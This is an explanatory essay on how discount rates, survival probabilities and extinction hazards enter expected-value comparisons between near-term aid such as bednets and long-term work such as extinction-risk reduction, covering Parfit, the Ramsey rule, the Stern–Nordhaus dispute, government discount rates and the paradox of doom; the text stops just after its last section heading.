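# How discounting and probability estimates set priorities between near-term and long-term risks

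## How does an expected-value comparison of risks work?

An expected-value comparison ranks uses of money or effort whose results are uncertain and arrive at different times. For each option, the analyst lists the possible results, assigns a number to how good each would be, multiplies that number by the result's probability, and adds up the products. Economists use this method for dams and climate policy, and charity evaluators use it for malaria nets. In recent decades, philosophers have applied much the same arithmetic to human extinction. Disputes over whether to spend the next million on disease, poverty or the dangers of advanced AI are often about which numbers to use, and sometimes about whether such a calculation should guide anyone.

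### One budget, three proposals

A foundation with $10 million to spend might receive three proposals. A health charity wants to hand out insecticide-treated bednets, which would do nearly all their good within three years. A research group wants to build clinical-trial sites in countries that have few, so that patients there get new treatments about fifteen years from now. A biosecurity team proposes work that would slightly lower the chance of human extinction.

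Real funders face choices like this. Coefficient Giving, an American funder called Open Philanthropy until 2025, announced in *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) that it was raising that year's funding for those recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell is a charity evaluator that looks for health programmes backed by strong evidence. A month earlier, in *Coefficient Giving RFP*, Mousa (2026) had invited proposals for health work suited to a world transformed by AI. She gives clinical-trial infrastructure in poorer countries as one example of an investment with a long lead time, and refers work on extinction-level threats to a separate fund.

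To compare outcomes, a funder needs a common unit. Coefficient Giving now wants each dollar of its health spending to do as much good as $1,000 given to someone who earns $50,000 a year, or else to buy a year of healthy life for every $100. Together, the two standards imply that a year of healthy life is worth $100,000, measured in dollars given to people at that income. This exchange rate is debatable, but the comparison requires one. The unit is easier to choose for bednets, since their main benefit is saving lives. Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The case for strong longtermism*, use a figure of about $4,000 per life saved, at which $10 million saves 2,500 people. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the good that money can do in the near future, though they grant that some more speculative project might do better.

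### The parts of the sum

The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If the trial sites have a one-in-four chance of leading to treatments that save 20,000 people, and otherwise achieve nothing, their expected value is 5,000 lives saved, even though neither outcome saves 5,000 people.

Timing complicates this, because something may happen before the benefit arrives. A hazard rate is the chance that an event happens in a given period if it has not happened before. The survival probability is the chance of reaching a given date without the event. With a hazard rate of 5% a year, it is 0.95 after one year, 0.95 × 0.95 after two, and 0.95¹⁵, or about 0.46, after fifteen. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) uses continuous time, where the survival probability is *e* raised to minus the accumulated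 hazard. For a constant 5%, that gives 0.47 after fifteen years, so the choice of method makes little difference here. The hazard rate can also change over time, and much of the later argument concerns whether it will fall.

A discount factor is the weight given to a benefit based on its date, and a discount rate is the yearly percentage by which that weight shrinks. At 3% a year, a benefit due in fifteen years has a factor of (1/1.03)^15, or 0.64. Greaves, in *Discounting for climate change*, stresses that the factor is very sensitive to small changes in the rate: at 3%, it is well below 0.1 for anything more than a century away, and close to zero after two centuries. Including a discount factor in the sum does not require discounting, since, as Greaves also points out, the factor can equal 1 at every date. Whether welfare should ever count for less merely because it comes later is a separate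 dispute.

With these pieces the general formula is short:

Total value = the sum, over all years, of survival probability × discount factor × value in that year

or, in symbols, V = Σ S(t) × D(t) × v(t). The last term is itself an expected value, so the chance that the trial sites simply fail belongs there. Suppose now that the discount rate is 3% and that each year brings a 5% chance of some event that would cancel the benefit. A benefit due in year 15 keeps 0.64 × 0.46 of its face value, or about 30%.

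| Years until the benefit | Discount factor at 3% | Survival probability at 5% | Share of face value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 78% |
| 15 | 0.64 | 0.46 | 30% |
| 50 | 0.23 | 0.08 | 1.8% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.006 | 0.03% |

On these assumptions, the trial sites must be expected to do about 2.6 times as much good as the bednets to rank equally. That figure depends entirely on the assumptions, and the 5% in particular is only an illustration.

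*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* (2019) sets two conditions for treating an event as one that "cancels" a benefit. The event's probability must come from outside the model, so that it doesn't depend on which option the funder picks, and what follows the event must be equally good or bad under every option. The years after the event then add the same amount to both sides of the comparison and can be dropped. In the choice between the bednets and the trial sites, extinction meets both conditions, or nearly does. A plague might not, because its toll would depend on how many people were alive to catch it, which earlier policy affects. The effects of a plague therefore belong in the value of the later years.

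The biosecurity project fails the first condition because its purpose is to change the probability of extinction, so it enters the formula through S(t). Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.1% a year, a figure that Trammell and Aschenbrenner take from Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics, and the project halves it for one year. The chance of surviving that year rises from 0.999 to 0.9995, an increase of about 0.05%. Reaching any later year requires surviving that one, so every later survival probability rises by the same proportion. The project's benefit is therefore about 0.05% of the expected value of every year that follows. Whether these gains add up to more than 2,500 lives depends on how many such years there are, how good they are, and how quickly the discount factor shrinks their value.

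Practitioners often combine hazard and discounting into one rate, which is convenient but can lead to double counting. GiveWell (2020), for example, arrived at a 4% discount rate in an internal note. Of this, 1.7 percentage points reflect the expectation that people will be richer later, so extra income will benefit them less. Another 1.4 points reflect the yearly chance that some upheaval stops the benefit from arriving, and 0.9 reflect early gains, such as better nutrition, that compound in ways the model misses. GiveWell includes nothing for pure time preference, the part of a discount rate that reduces the value of welfare only because it comes later. A second researcher would have chosen 6% but thought 4% reasonable. GiveWell applies the rate to income gains but does not discount deaths averted. In the formula above, the 1.4 points belong in the survival probability, so using the full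 4% and also multiplying by the chance that no upheaval occurs would count the same risk twice.

### Where the method comes from

The comparison uses the method of cost-benefit analysis. An analyst lists a project's costs and benefits by date, multiplies each by a discount factor, and sums them to a net present value. If the total is positive, the benefits outweigh the costs. Rendall recounts that in 2004 the American judge Richard Posner applied this approach to extinction and estimated its cost, by his own account very conservatively, at $600 trillion. Divided among the roughly 6.4 billion people alive in 2004, that is less than $100,000 each, so the estimate can include little value for later generations.

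The reason for thinking that later generations might dominate the sum comes from *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984). In its last pages, Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the two wars is very much greater than the difference between peace and the war that kills 99%, though he thought most people believe the opposite.

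Parfit's reason for this ranking is the future that total extinction would prevent. Civilisation began a few thousand years ago, and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion, so that future may be vastly longer than the history so far. If only deaths counted, the ranking would look plainly wrong, because with today's population of about eight billion, moving from 99% to 100% adds some 80 million deaths to a toll of about 7.9 billion. The comparison also assumes that the surviving 1% would rebuild. *High risk, low reward*, a recent critique of the conclusions that some of Parfit's followers have drawn, allows centuries for the recovery in its retelling.

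Parfit expected support from two different groups. Classical utilitarians would regret the lost happiness of everyone who would have lived. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would regret the loss of future science, art and progress towards a just world. The formula suits the first view better because it adds up value year by year, and it is not obvious how to express a civilisation's highest achievements as an annual amount.

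### Existential risk, longtermism and the AI transition

An existential risk, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in 2013, is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. On this definition, Parfit's war that kills 99% of people is an existential catastrophe only if the survivors never recover. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a narrower definition, which includes a non-extinction catastrophe only if the loss of welfare is as complete and permanent as extinction would be. The difference affects the formula because extinction brings the value of every later year to zero, while a permanent collapse might leave it low but above zero.

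Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a main moral priority. Greaves and MacAskill defend a strong form, on which those effects are the most important consideration in the most important decisions people face today. On their view, every option in these decisions that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good in the far future than in the near future. By the far future they mean everything from some distant date onwards, say a hundred years from now. Their claim is comparative and doesn't imply that saving 2,500 people from malaria is a small thing.

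An AI transition is the arrival of AI able to change the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The definition derives from one Open Philanthropy adopted in 2016 for "transformative AI". In *What Open Philanthropy means by "transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) complained that most people who encountered that definition pictured something far too small. To show the scale, he charted six measures of human power and well-being over recorded history. The change after the industrial revolution was much larger than those that came with the Black Death or the two world wars.

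The definition doesn't specify whether the change is good or bad. In *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, Coefficient Giving says it is unclear whether things would go well or poorly. An AI transition might therefore affect the calculation by raising the yearly chance of extinction, making later years much better or worse, or cancelling the benefits expected from a slow project. The last effect needs to be checked for each project. For example, Mousa considers a future in which AI achieves decades of biomedical progress in a few years, and the bottleneck becomes approving new treatments and getting them to the poor. Trial sites built in advance might then be worth more than their founders expected.

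All of these problems, from malaria to extinction, are present concerns, meaning that they compete for resources today, whether their harms fall now or later. Because they draw on the same budgets, an estimate for one can change the rank of another. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues that because many longtermists name AI as the leading existential risk of the century, doubts about that risk may make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

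### When the harm falls, when to act, and whose welfare counts

People usually sort these problems into "near-term" and "long-term", but Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, found that writers on AI use these labels to mean different things. Some mean the date when a problem arises, while others mean how advanced the technology behind it is, how certain the problem is, how many people it affects or how long its effects last. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) objects to "long term" because the loss of control over AI that the label usually refers to may do significant harm within a decade.

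When ranking risks, it helps to distinguish the date of the harm, the deadline for acting, and the people whose welfare counts. The date of the harm fixes the year *t*, and with it the discount factor and the survival probability. The choice of whose welfare counts determines what goes into the value of each year. The deadline determines which options are still open when the funder compares them, but it does not appear in the formula. The trial sites, for example, would prevent deaths fifteen years from now only if construction starts long before then.

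Prunkl and Whittlestone describe an exchange about how soon superhuman AI might arrive and whether to prepare for it now. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni disputed Bostrom's warnings about such AI, citing a survey in which experts did not expect it soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument never relied on its being imminent. It can still make sense to start work early on a distant harm if the work will take a long time. On Prunkl and Whittlestone's reading, the two sides really disagreed about how important and how feasible it was to start now.

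The date of a harm is also a poor guide to whose welfare makes it important. Parfit's wars could break out next year and kill only people already alive, yet he distinguishes the second from the first because of people who would have lived centuries later. Biased algorithms, a standard example of a near-term problem, may also entrench inequalities that last for generations. Conversely, lowering the chance of extinction over the coming decade by one in a million would save, in expectation, about 8,000 of the people alive today, without counting any future lives.

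## Should a benefit count for less because it comes later?

There are two main reasons to give a later benefit less weight. People may be richer by then, so an extra dollar does them less good, or their welfare may itself deserve less weight because of its date. Economists combine both reasons in the Ramsey rule, which they trace to a 1928 paper on saving by Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician. Few people who discount at all dispute the first reason. The second is much more controversial, and it is the only one of the two that matters when the benefit is measured in deaths prevented rather than dollars.

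### The Ramsey rule

Suppose a typical person could receive one extra dollar either today or in *t* years. Economists usually assume that the welfare a person gets from one more dollar is proportional to *c*^(−η), where *c* is what they already spend. The exponent η, called the elasticity of marginal utility or, more simply, curvature, measures how fast extra money loses value as people get richer. With a curvature of 1, doubling someone's spending halves the value of their next dollar. With a curvature of 1.5, doubling it reduces that value to about 35% of what it was.

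If spending grows at a yearly rate *g*, it will be *e*^(gt) times higher after *t* years, and the later dollar will buy only *e*^(−ηgt) times as much welfare as a dollar today. If society also gives less weight to later welfare, at a yearly rate δ, the later dollar shrinks by a further *e*^(−δt). Multiplying the two gives *e*^(−(δ+ηg)t), which is the discount factor for a yearly rate of

r = δ + ηg

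or, in words, discount rate = pure time preference + (curvature × growth rate).

With no pure time preference and a curvature of 1.5, growth of 2% a year gives a discount rate of 3%. If an AI transition raised growth to 10%, the rate would be 15%. A million dollars due in twenty years is worth about $550,000 today at 3%, but only $50,000 to $60,000 at 15%, depending on whether interest compounds continuously or annually.

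The growth term applies to money and not to lives. A bereaved family in a rich society has lost no less than one in a poor society, so growth gives no reason to count a later death for less. Until 2026 the UK government discounted most benefits at 3.5% but health at 1.5%, because it left the 2% for growing wealth out of the health rate. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the UK Treasury, recommend converting health into money each year and then using the ordinary rate. They point out that this hardly changes the result if the money value of health rises by 2% a year. That value rises because people who grow richer are willing to pay more for the same year of life.

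The growth rate in the rule is an average, so it can be high even when some people's incomes do not grow. Parfit objected that some people in the future will be no better off than we are, and that it is wrong to discount their welfare because they were born at the same time as luckier people. Beard and Kaczmarek reply in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference* that the main duty to help them should fall on their own rich contemporaries, who could do so with less sacrifice. That may be right about who should pay, but how much a dollar benefits a poor farmer still depends on the farmer's own income. An analyst who wants to value extra farm income in 2045 therefore needs a forecast of those farmers' incomes, even if the world economy is growing at 10%.

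### What a small yearly rate does over centuries

Pure time preference applies to every kind of benefit, including lives saved. At a rate of 1% a year, one death now counts as much as about 145 deaths 500 years from now (1.01^500). At 0.1%, it counts as much as about 1.6. The table shows how many later deaths would count as much as one death today.

| Pure time preference | In 100 years | In 500 years | In 1,000 years |
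|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1.1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 0.5% | 1.6 | 12 | 147 |
| 1% | 2.7 | 145 | 21,000 |
| 1.5% | 4.4 | 1,700 | 2.9 million |

These rates make little difference to health programmes that pay off within a few years, but they can determine whether preventing extinction takes priority. If population and welfare stay constant, a rate of 1% means that all future years together count for at most 100 years at today's weight. At 0.1%, they count for at most 1,000. Parfit's comparison of the two nuclear wars relied on a future that might last a billion years, and a 1% rate gives almost no weight to nearly all of those years.

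### The case for zero

Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, argued that from the point of view of the universe, the date at which someone lives cannot affect the value of their happiness. His argument rests on impartiality, since a year of pain is equally bad for the person who suffers it whether it comes in 2030 or 2530. As *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* notes, he still accepted that our uncertainty about distant effects could justify treating them differently in practice.

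Ramsey called discounting later welfare "ethically indefensible" and attributed it to weakness of imagination. He may have been less sure of this privately. Beard and Kaczmarek quote another of his papers, in which he pictures the world in perspective, with people in the foreground and the stars as small as threepenny bits. He applied the same perspective to time, and remarked that the world's eventual cooling has almost no present value when discounted at a compound rate.

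In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), Tyler Cowen and Derek Parfit ask readers to imagine learning, at twenty-one, that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted an extra helping of dessert. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's Egypt would have counted for as much as about 400 million deaths two thousand years later. Few people alive today would accept that their deaths mattered so little, and it is hard to see why people born two thousand years from now should accept the same judgment about theirs.

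Parfit spends much of the rest of his case showing that the usual reasons for discounting are reasons for something else. For example, distant effects are often less certain, but then we should discount them for being improbable, not for being later. Time is a poor guide to probability, since some distant harms, such as leaks from badly stored nuclear waste, may be close to certain, while some harms that could happen next year are very unlikely.

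*Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* replies that we need not choose between time and probability, because a discount rate can include the chance that some outside event cancels a benefit. This is a valid way to account for that chance, but it doesn't refute Parfit's main claim, because someone who includes the chance in the survival probability instead can still set pure time preference at zero.

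### Do markets reveal the right rate?

One argument for a positive rate is that most people would rather have a benefit sooner and ask for interest before they will wait. Beard and Kaczmarek explain that Ramsey kept δ in his equations partly for this reason. A society's long-term interest rate depends on its marginal saver, the person who is indifferent between saving and borrowing at the current rate, and that person may well be impatient. On this view, a government that sets δ at zero overrides its citizens' preferences with a philosophical judgment.

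The argument also has a practical version. If private investments earn 5% a year, a government that spends money on a sea wall returning 2% leaves future generations poorer than if it had invested the money at 5% and passed on the proceeds.

The argument from returns is right about the opportunity cost of money, but a high return on capital doesn't make a later death less bad. It also depends on someone actually investing the money and passing it on for a century. The appeal to citizens' preferences relies on the choices of savers, who are mostly trading off years within their own lives or leaving money to heirs they choose. People not yet born take no part in these trades, so a saver's impatience to buy a new car is weak evidence of what anyone owes them.

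Market data also cannot isolate pure time preference. Freeman and Groom report that long-dated British government bonds were yielding about 2% above inflation in June 2026. With their preferred figures of 1.25 for curvature and 1.5% for growth, the wealth term is nearly 1.9%, which leaves only about 0.1% for pure time preference. But they also estimate that the risk of a severe economic shock lowers the yield by half a percentage point, because it makes people save more. Correcting for this raises the remainder to about 0.6%. With the same correction, the remainder ranges from 1% if curvature is 1, the bottom of their range, to 0.25% if it is 1.5, the top. The same bond yield is therefore consistent with any of these values, and the table above shows that their effect over 500 years ranges from a modest discount to a drastic one.

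### Would zero demand too much of us?

The economist Kenneth Arrow, building on work by Tjalling Koopmans, objected that a rate of zero would require enormous sacrifices from people alive now. The Ramsey rule shows why. Suppose invested money always earns a return *R* and output is proportional to the capital stock. On the best path, people save until the return equals the discount rate, so R = δ + ηg. Capital grows at a rate equal to the share of income saved times *R*, so the best share to save is *g*/*R*, or (R − δ)/(ηR).

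If pure time preference (δ) is zero, the share of income each generation should save is 1/η, whatever the return. When η, the curvature of the utility function, is 1.5, that share is two-thirds, far more than almost any country saves. With a 5% return and pure time preference of 2%, it falls to 40%. In a 1999 paper, *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming*, Arrow granted that treating all generations alike is a reasonable demand, but thought it clashed with a very strong intuition that nobody has to save so much.

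The result also depends on the other parameter, curvature. A curvature of 3 would reduce the required saving to a third even with no pure time preference, because it makes sacrifices by the poor for the rich much less worthwhile. Parfit replies more generally that if morality may not demand more than a certain sacrifice, we should state that limit directly. A discount rate is a bad substitute because it also reduces the weight of harms that we could avoid at almost no cost. A 1% rate isn't needed to excuse people from impoverishing themselves, and it would also permit a company to bury dangerous waste to save a little money, as long as the deaths came late enough.

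The philosopher Christian Tarsney points out that impartial concern for today's poor is also very demanding, yet hardly anyone concludes that we should discount people's welfare by how far away they live. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* agrees that distance shouldn't matter but argues that the far future differs in scale. The rich could end extreme poverty at a minor cost if they coordinated, whereas giving full weight to everyone in the coming millennia would make present people "slaves to the future". This is a serious worry about acting on the sum without limit, but it seems to me a weaker objection to the weights themselves, for Parfit's reason.

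Koopmans also had a more technical argument for discounting. If the future has no end, two policies may both produce infinite undiscounted welfare, so their totals don't show which is better. Koopmans showed that a few plausible-looking axioms for ranking endless streams of consumption imply a positive discount rate on welfare. John Broome, a philosopher and economist, instead treats this result as grounds for rejecting one of the axioms, continuity, which roughly requires that small changes to a stream never cause jumps in its ranking. The problem of comparing infinite totals also disappears if humanity is sure to end at some point and expected total welfare is finite.

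### Partiality to those near us

Most people think that a parent may refuse to turn a runaway trolley towards their own child, even to save five strangers. They think the parent has a special reason to protect the child, not that the child's life is worth more than the five others. Beard and Kaczmarek, who defend a positive discount rate, argue that the passage of time can similarly give us less reason to promote later welfare without making that welfare less valuable.

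Andreas Mogensen applies this idea to whole generations. An individual donor has no family tie to most people born in 2060, but the people alive today are, as a group, the parents of the next generation and only remote ancestors of those born in 2500. We may therefore collectively have more reason to care about the next generation. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship, but acknowledges that it depends on distance in the family tree, which does not exactly match distance in time. Harry Lloyd's *Time Discounting, Consistency, and Special Obligations* (2021) goes further, defending the view that closeness in time always strengthens certain duties, including the duty to save lives. Lloyd compares this to the special obligations that many philosophers already accept.

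Critics can reply to Lloyd that a parent and child share a life, whereas a donor may have no more connection to a stranger born this year than to one born in 2500. Mogensen's argument avoids this difficulty, but it is still far from supporting any particular rate. Kinship does not imply that concern must shrink by the same percentage every year, or that we should care 145 times as much about someone alive now as about someone living five centuries from now. Partiality also gives people more latitude in choosing whom to help than in choosing whom to harm, so a mother may feed her own children first but may not poison a neighbour's well to do it.

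### Stern, Nordhaus and the experts

The best-known dispute over these numbers followed Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of climate economics. Stern set δ at 0.1%, only to account for the chance of human extinction. With a curvature of 1 and growth of about 1.3%, this gave a discount rate of 1.4%. William Nordhaus, whose model of climate and the economy was already widely used, chose a δ of 1.5% and a curvature of 2. With growth of about 2%, his discount rate was 5.5%, close to the return on capital that he wanted his model to match.

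At Stern's discount rate, $1 trillion of climate damage in a century is worth about $250 billion today, compared with less than $5 billion at Nordhaus's. Most of this gap comes from curvature and growth, although people often present it as a dispute about pure time preference. If Nordhaus had adopted Stern's 0.1% for pure time preference and changed nothing else, his discount rate would have been 4.1% and the damage would be worth about $18 billion, still less than a tenth of Stern's figure.

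Nordhaus defended a high curvature as a sign of how much we mind inequality between generations. He argued that if our descendants will be richer, we should be slow to make sacrifices for them. Stern and his co-author Taylor replied that the same curvature also applies to inequality today. With a curvature of 3, which Nordhaus had used in one example, a dollar is worth 5³, or 125, times as much to someone with a fifth of a rich person's resources. A transfer from the rich person would then do good even if more than 99% of it was lost on the way. On this reasoning, someone who cites inequality as a reason to spend less on the future should also want very large transfers to the poor now.

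Moritz Drupp, Mark Freeman, Ben Groom and Frikk Nesje surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting for *Discounting Disentangled* (2018). For the annual rate of pure time preference, the mean answer was 1.1%, the median was 0.5%, and the most common was zero. A minority who gave high rates pulled the mean up. At the mean rate, one death now counts for as much as about 240 deaths 500 years from now, compared with 12 at the median and one at the most common answer. The survey is useful evidence of how far specialists disagree, but it cannot settle the moral question of whether later benefits should count for less.

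### The rates governments use now

British departments must follow HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2013) when they appraise major spending. On 28 October 2026, the Treasury updated its approach to discounting and cut the headline rate from 3.5% to 3% (University of York, 2026). The cut followed Freeman and Groom's review, which left pure time preference unchanged.

| Part of the UK rate | Before the change | Freeman and Groom's recommendation |
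|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Curvature × growth | 1 × 2% = 2% | 1.25 × 1.5% = 1.9% |
| Effect of rare economic disasters | 0% | −0.5% |
| Adjustment to match other evidence | 0% | +0.1% |
| Allowance for catastrophe (before) or project risk (after) | 1% | 1% |
| Headline rate | 3.5% | 3% |

Freeman and Groom also recommend 1.5% for projects that bring the most benefit when society is in serious trouble, such as preparation for pandemics. At that rate, a benefit thirty years away would be worth about 55% more than at 3%. Their proposed rates decline for more distant benefits. Beyond 125 years, they want analysts to stop using a standard rate and assess the effects on welfare explicitly, because tiny errors in the rate would dominate the result.

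The United States has moved in the opposite direction. Circular A-4, the federal guidance on analysing regulations, had used two discount rates since 2003, one of 3% based on how people trade consumption over time and one of 7% based on the return to private capital. A 2023 revision replaced both with 2%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. An article also called *Circular A-4* (2025) explains that the revision dropped the 7% rate and instead put a separate price on any private investment that a policy displaces.

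The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew the revision in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. That April, OMB's director also revoked the 2023 text of the companion guidance on federal programmes and reinstated the 1992 text, which has a base discount rate of 7% (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). A benefit of $1 billion due in a century is worth $138 million today at 2%, $52 million at 3% and about $1.2 million at 7%.

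## How does the chance of extinction act as a discount rate?

Someone who thinks that welfare matters equally at every date still has a reason to give later benefits less weight, because humanity may not survive to enjoy them. If the chance of extinction is the same every year, it acts as a constant discount rate. When that yearly chance is *h*, humanity survives *t* years with probability (1 − *h*)^t, so a benefit *t* years away is multiplied by (1 − *h*)^t. A discount rate of δ multiplies the benefit by 1/(1 + δ)^t, which is the same amount when δ = *h*/(1 − *h*). A yearly extinction chance of 0.1% is therefore equivalent to a discount rate of 0.1001%, which is almost the same number.

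Hazards this small have little effect on projects that pay off soon. At 0.1% a year, the clinical-trial sites from the opening example keep 98.5% of their value after fifteen years, and even at 1% they keep 86%. As with pure time preference, the effect on the far future is much larger. Humanity's expected future is 1,000 years (1/0.001) at a constant hazard of 0.1% a year, but only 100 years at 1%.

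This steady yearly discount depends on nobody knowing when extinction will come. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows that a known extinction date would give no reason to discount anything before it. If an asteroid were certain to kill everyone in 2200, a benefit in 2150 would keep its full weight and a benefit in 2250 would have none.

Discounting for extinction also avoids the problem that the Cleopatra example raised for pure time preference. John Broome similarly objects that, at a high enough discount rate, people who lived before Julius Caesar should have thought his wars worse than the two world wars. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* replies that a discount for risk depends on what people know. People before Caesar had reason to discount deaths in the twentieth century because they couldn't be sure that anyone would be alive then. We know that people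 were, so we have no such reason. If Caesar's ancestors had been given proof that the world wars would happen, they would have had no reason to discount those deaths either.

### Is 0.1% a year too high or too low?

*Extinction risk and longtermism*, an essay criticising the philosopher David Thorstad's case against longtermism, calculates humanity's chances of survival if Stern's extinction rate of 0.1% a year never changed. They would be about 90% over a century, 0.7% over 5,000 years, and less than one in 22,000 over 10,000 years. The essay calls the first figure plausible but the other two much too low.

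In *Global Extinction and Animal Welfare*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (2018) puts the rate below 0.01% a year, and he thinks Stern's figure was at least ten times too high. The rarity of natural disasters gives some support for a low rate, since asteroids large enough to cause global damage, though not extinction, strike only about once in 120,000 years. But Ng considers man-made dangers more threatening, and says the rate can stay low if humanity acts responsibly over the next century or two. His 0.01% therefore seems more convincing as a long-run rate if humanity gets through this period than as an estimate of the danger now.

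Others think the danger is much greater. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who in 2003 gave our present civilisation even odds of surviving to the end of the century. Spread evenly over the years, that is a hazard of about 0.7% a year. However, civilisation could collapse without everyone dying, so this is not an estimate of extinction alone.

| Yearly hazard | Expected future | Chance of surviving 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
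|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% (Ng's upper limit) | 10,000 years | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% (Stern) | 1,000 years | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.7% (from Rees's odds) | about 140 years | 50% | 0.09% | almost zero |

Ng also discusses an argument for a high rate based on the apparent absence of aliens. Our galaxy has many billions of stars, so if even a few of their planets produced civilisations like ours, we might expect to have met one. Perhaps we haven't because most civilisations destroy themselves soon after reaching our level of technology. Ng answers that the galaxy is 100,000 light years across, so most visitors would need tens of thousands or even millions of years to reach us. This answer is weak because the galaxy is more than ten billion years old, which would have given an early civilisation plenty of time. A better answer is that we would also meet nobody if intelligent life hardly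 ever arose, so we can infer little from their absence about how long civilisations last.

The right rate also depends on the project, because the discount should cover every event that would make it irrelevant. For climate policy, *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* tentatively adds 0.01% a year for the chance that humanity leaves Earth, and another 0.01% for the chance that people stay but protect themselves from the climate, perhaps under domes. With Stern's 0.1% for extinction, the total is 0.12% a year.

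Many catastrophes, however, don't belong in the rate. *Extinction risk and longtermism* points out that a nuclear war would probably not kill everyone, and the survivors might live for a very long time in the climate we leave them. Other species would probably survive even a biological weapon that killed every human, so an analyst who counts animal welfare has less reason to discount the effects of today's policies on animals.

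### The paradox of doom

Growiec and Prettner argue that the more people fear extinction, the less incentive they have to prevent it. In their model, everyone faces the same extinction risk each year, *M*. As long as humanity survives, each person also faces a separate yearly risk of dying, *m*, which is the same at every age. These two risks are the only reasons for discounting in the model.

A selfish person cares only about what they will live to consume, so it makes no difference to them whether they die alone or along with everyone else. Their chance of being alive after *t* years is (1 − *m*)^t × (1 − *M*)^t, so they discount at a rate of roughly *m* + *M*.

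The head of a dynasty, by contrast, cares equally about every member of the family, including those not yet born. If the yearly birth rate is *b*, the family's size is multiplied by (1 + *b*)(1 − *m*) each year. When births exactly replace deaths, that product is 1, so individual mortality cancels out and the dynasty discounts only for extinction risk, by a factor of (1 − *M*)^t. If the family grows, its discount rate is lower, at about *M* + *m* − *b*, because more descendants will be alive to enjoy a later benefit.

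The table shows how much weight each gives to a benefit 50 years away, assuming individuals have a 2% chance of dying each year.

| | Extinction risk of 0.1% a year | Extinction risk of 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish person | 35% | 22% |
| Dynasty of constant size | 95% | 61% |

Caring about one's descendants doesn't cancel the discount for extinction, because having children protects a family line against the death of one member but not against the death of everyone. Growiec and Prettner conclude that people who come to see extinction as more likely will become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it, which makes extinction more likely. They suggest this helps explain why societies spend so little on preventing pandemics, climate change and disasters caused by AI.

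The perceived risk of extinction is a weak explanation of current behaviour. Growiec and Prettner themselves cite a meta-analysis of experiments in which people discounted later rewards by an average of about 33% a year, and they note that macroeconomic models typically use about 5%. Raising the perceived risk from 0.1% to 1% would make little difference to people who are already that impatient. They also say that governments now act as if the risk were close to zero, in which case fear of extinction can't be what makes those governments impatient.

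### When the action changes the hazard

A more basic problem is that the paradox treats the hazard as fixed while people are deciding whether to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner allow an exception if people believe a particular measure would lower the risk. But this belief is the usual reason for funding prevention, so the exception covers most of the cases the paradox is meant to explain.

Ng compares the choice to owning a house threatened by bushfire. The greater the danger, the less sense it makes to redecorate and the more sense it makes to clear the brush. Suppose the chance of losing the house this year rises from 1% to 10%. The expected value of a new kitchen at the end of the year falls slightly, from 99% to 90% of its value in a safe house. The value of clearing enough brush to halve the danger rises from 0.5% to 5% of the value of the house.

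But Ng showed in an earlier article, *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy* (2016), that greater danger doesn't always strengthen the case for prevention. Suppose the house must survive two summers to be useful, it has the same chance *p* of burning down in each, and clearing the brush halves that chance only in the first. Clearing then raises the chance of surviving both summers by (*p*/2) × (1 − *p*). The gain is 4.5 percentage points when *p* is 10% and 12.5 points when it is 50%, but only 4.5 points when it is 90%, because a house saved in the first summer will almost certainly burn down in the second.

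Growiec and Prettner's conclusion is therefore partly right. A higher risk of extinction can weaken the case for protection that is temporary or slow to arrive, such as an asteroid defence that takes thirty years to build, but it strengthens the case for protection that works soon and lasts.

Climate economics goes wrong when analysts take the extinction hazard as given, because they then treat climate policy only as a trade between our consumption and that of our descendants. At a discount rate of 5%, an income of $10,000 a year that starts in 201 years and continues forever is worth less than $12 today, so the distant future hardly counts. But if warming could cause extinction, the policy also affects whether those descendants exist. Ng imagines that strong environmental protection reduces growth from 1.5% to 1.4% a year. After 300 years, people would be about 65 times as rich as we are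 instead of 87 times. That difference matters little if the faster path carries a serious risk that those people will never be born.

As with the biosecurity project in the opening example, a policy's effect on extinction risk belongs in the survival probability, which an analyst must calculate once with the policy and once without it. In *Intergenerational equity under catastrophic climate change*, Méjean et al. built a climate model in which policy changes the chance of an early extinction. In their results, that chance influenced which policy was best more than ordinary climate damage did. A fixed rate such as Stern's 0.1% applies equally to every policy, so it doesn't account for the benefit of making extinction less likely.

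### Why an uncertain hazard gives a falling rate

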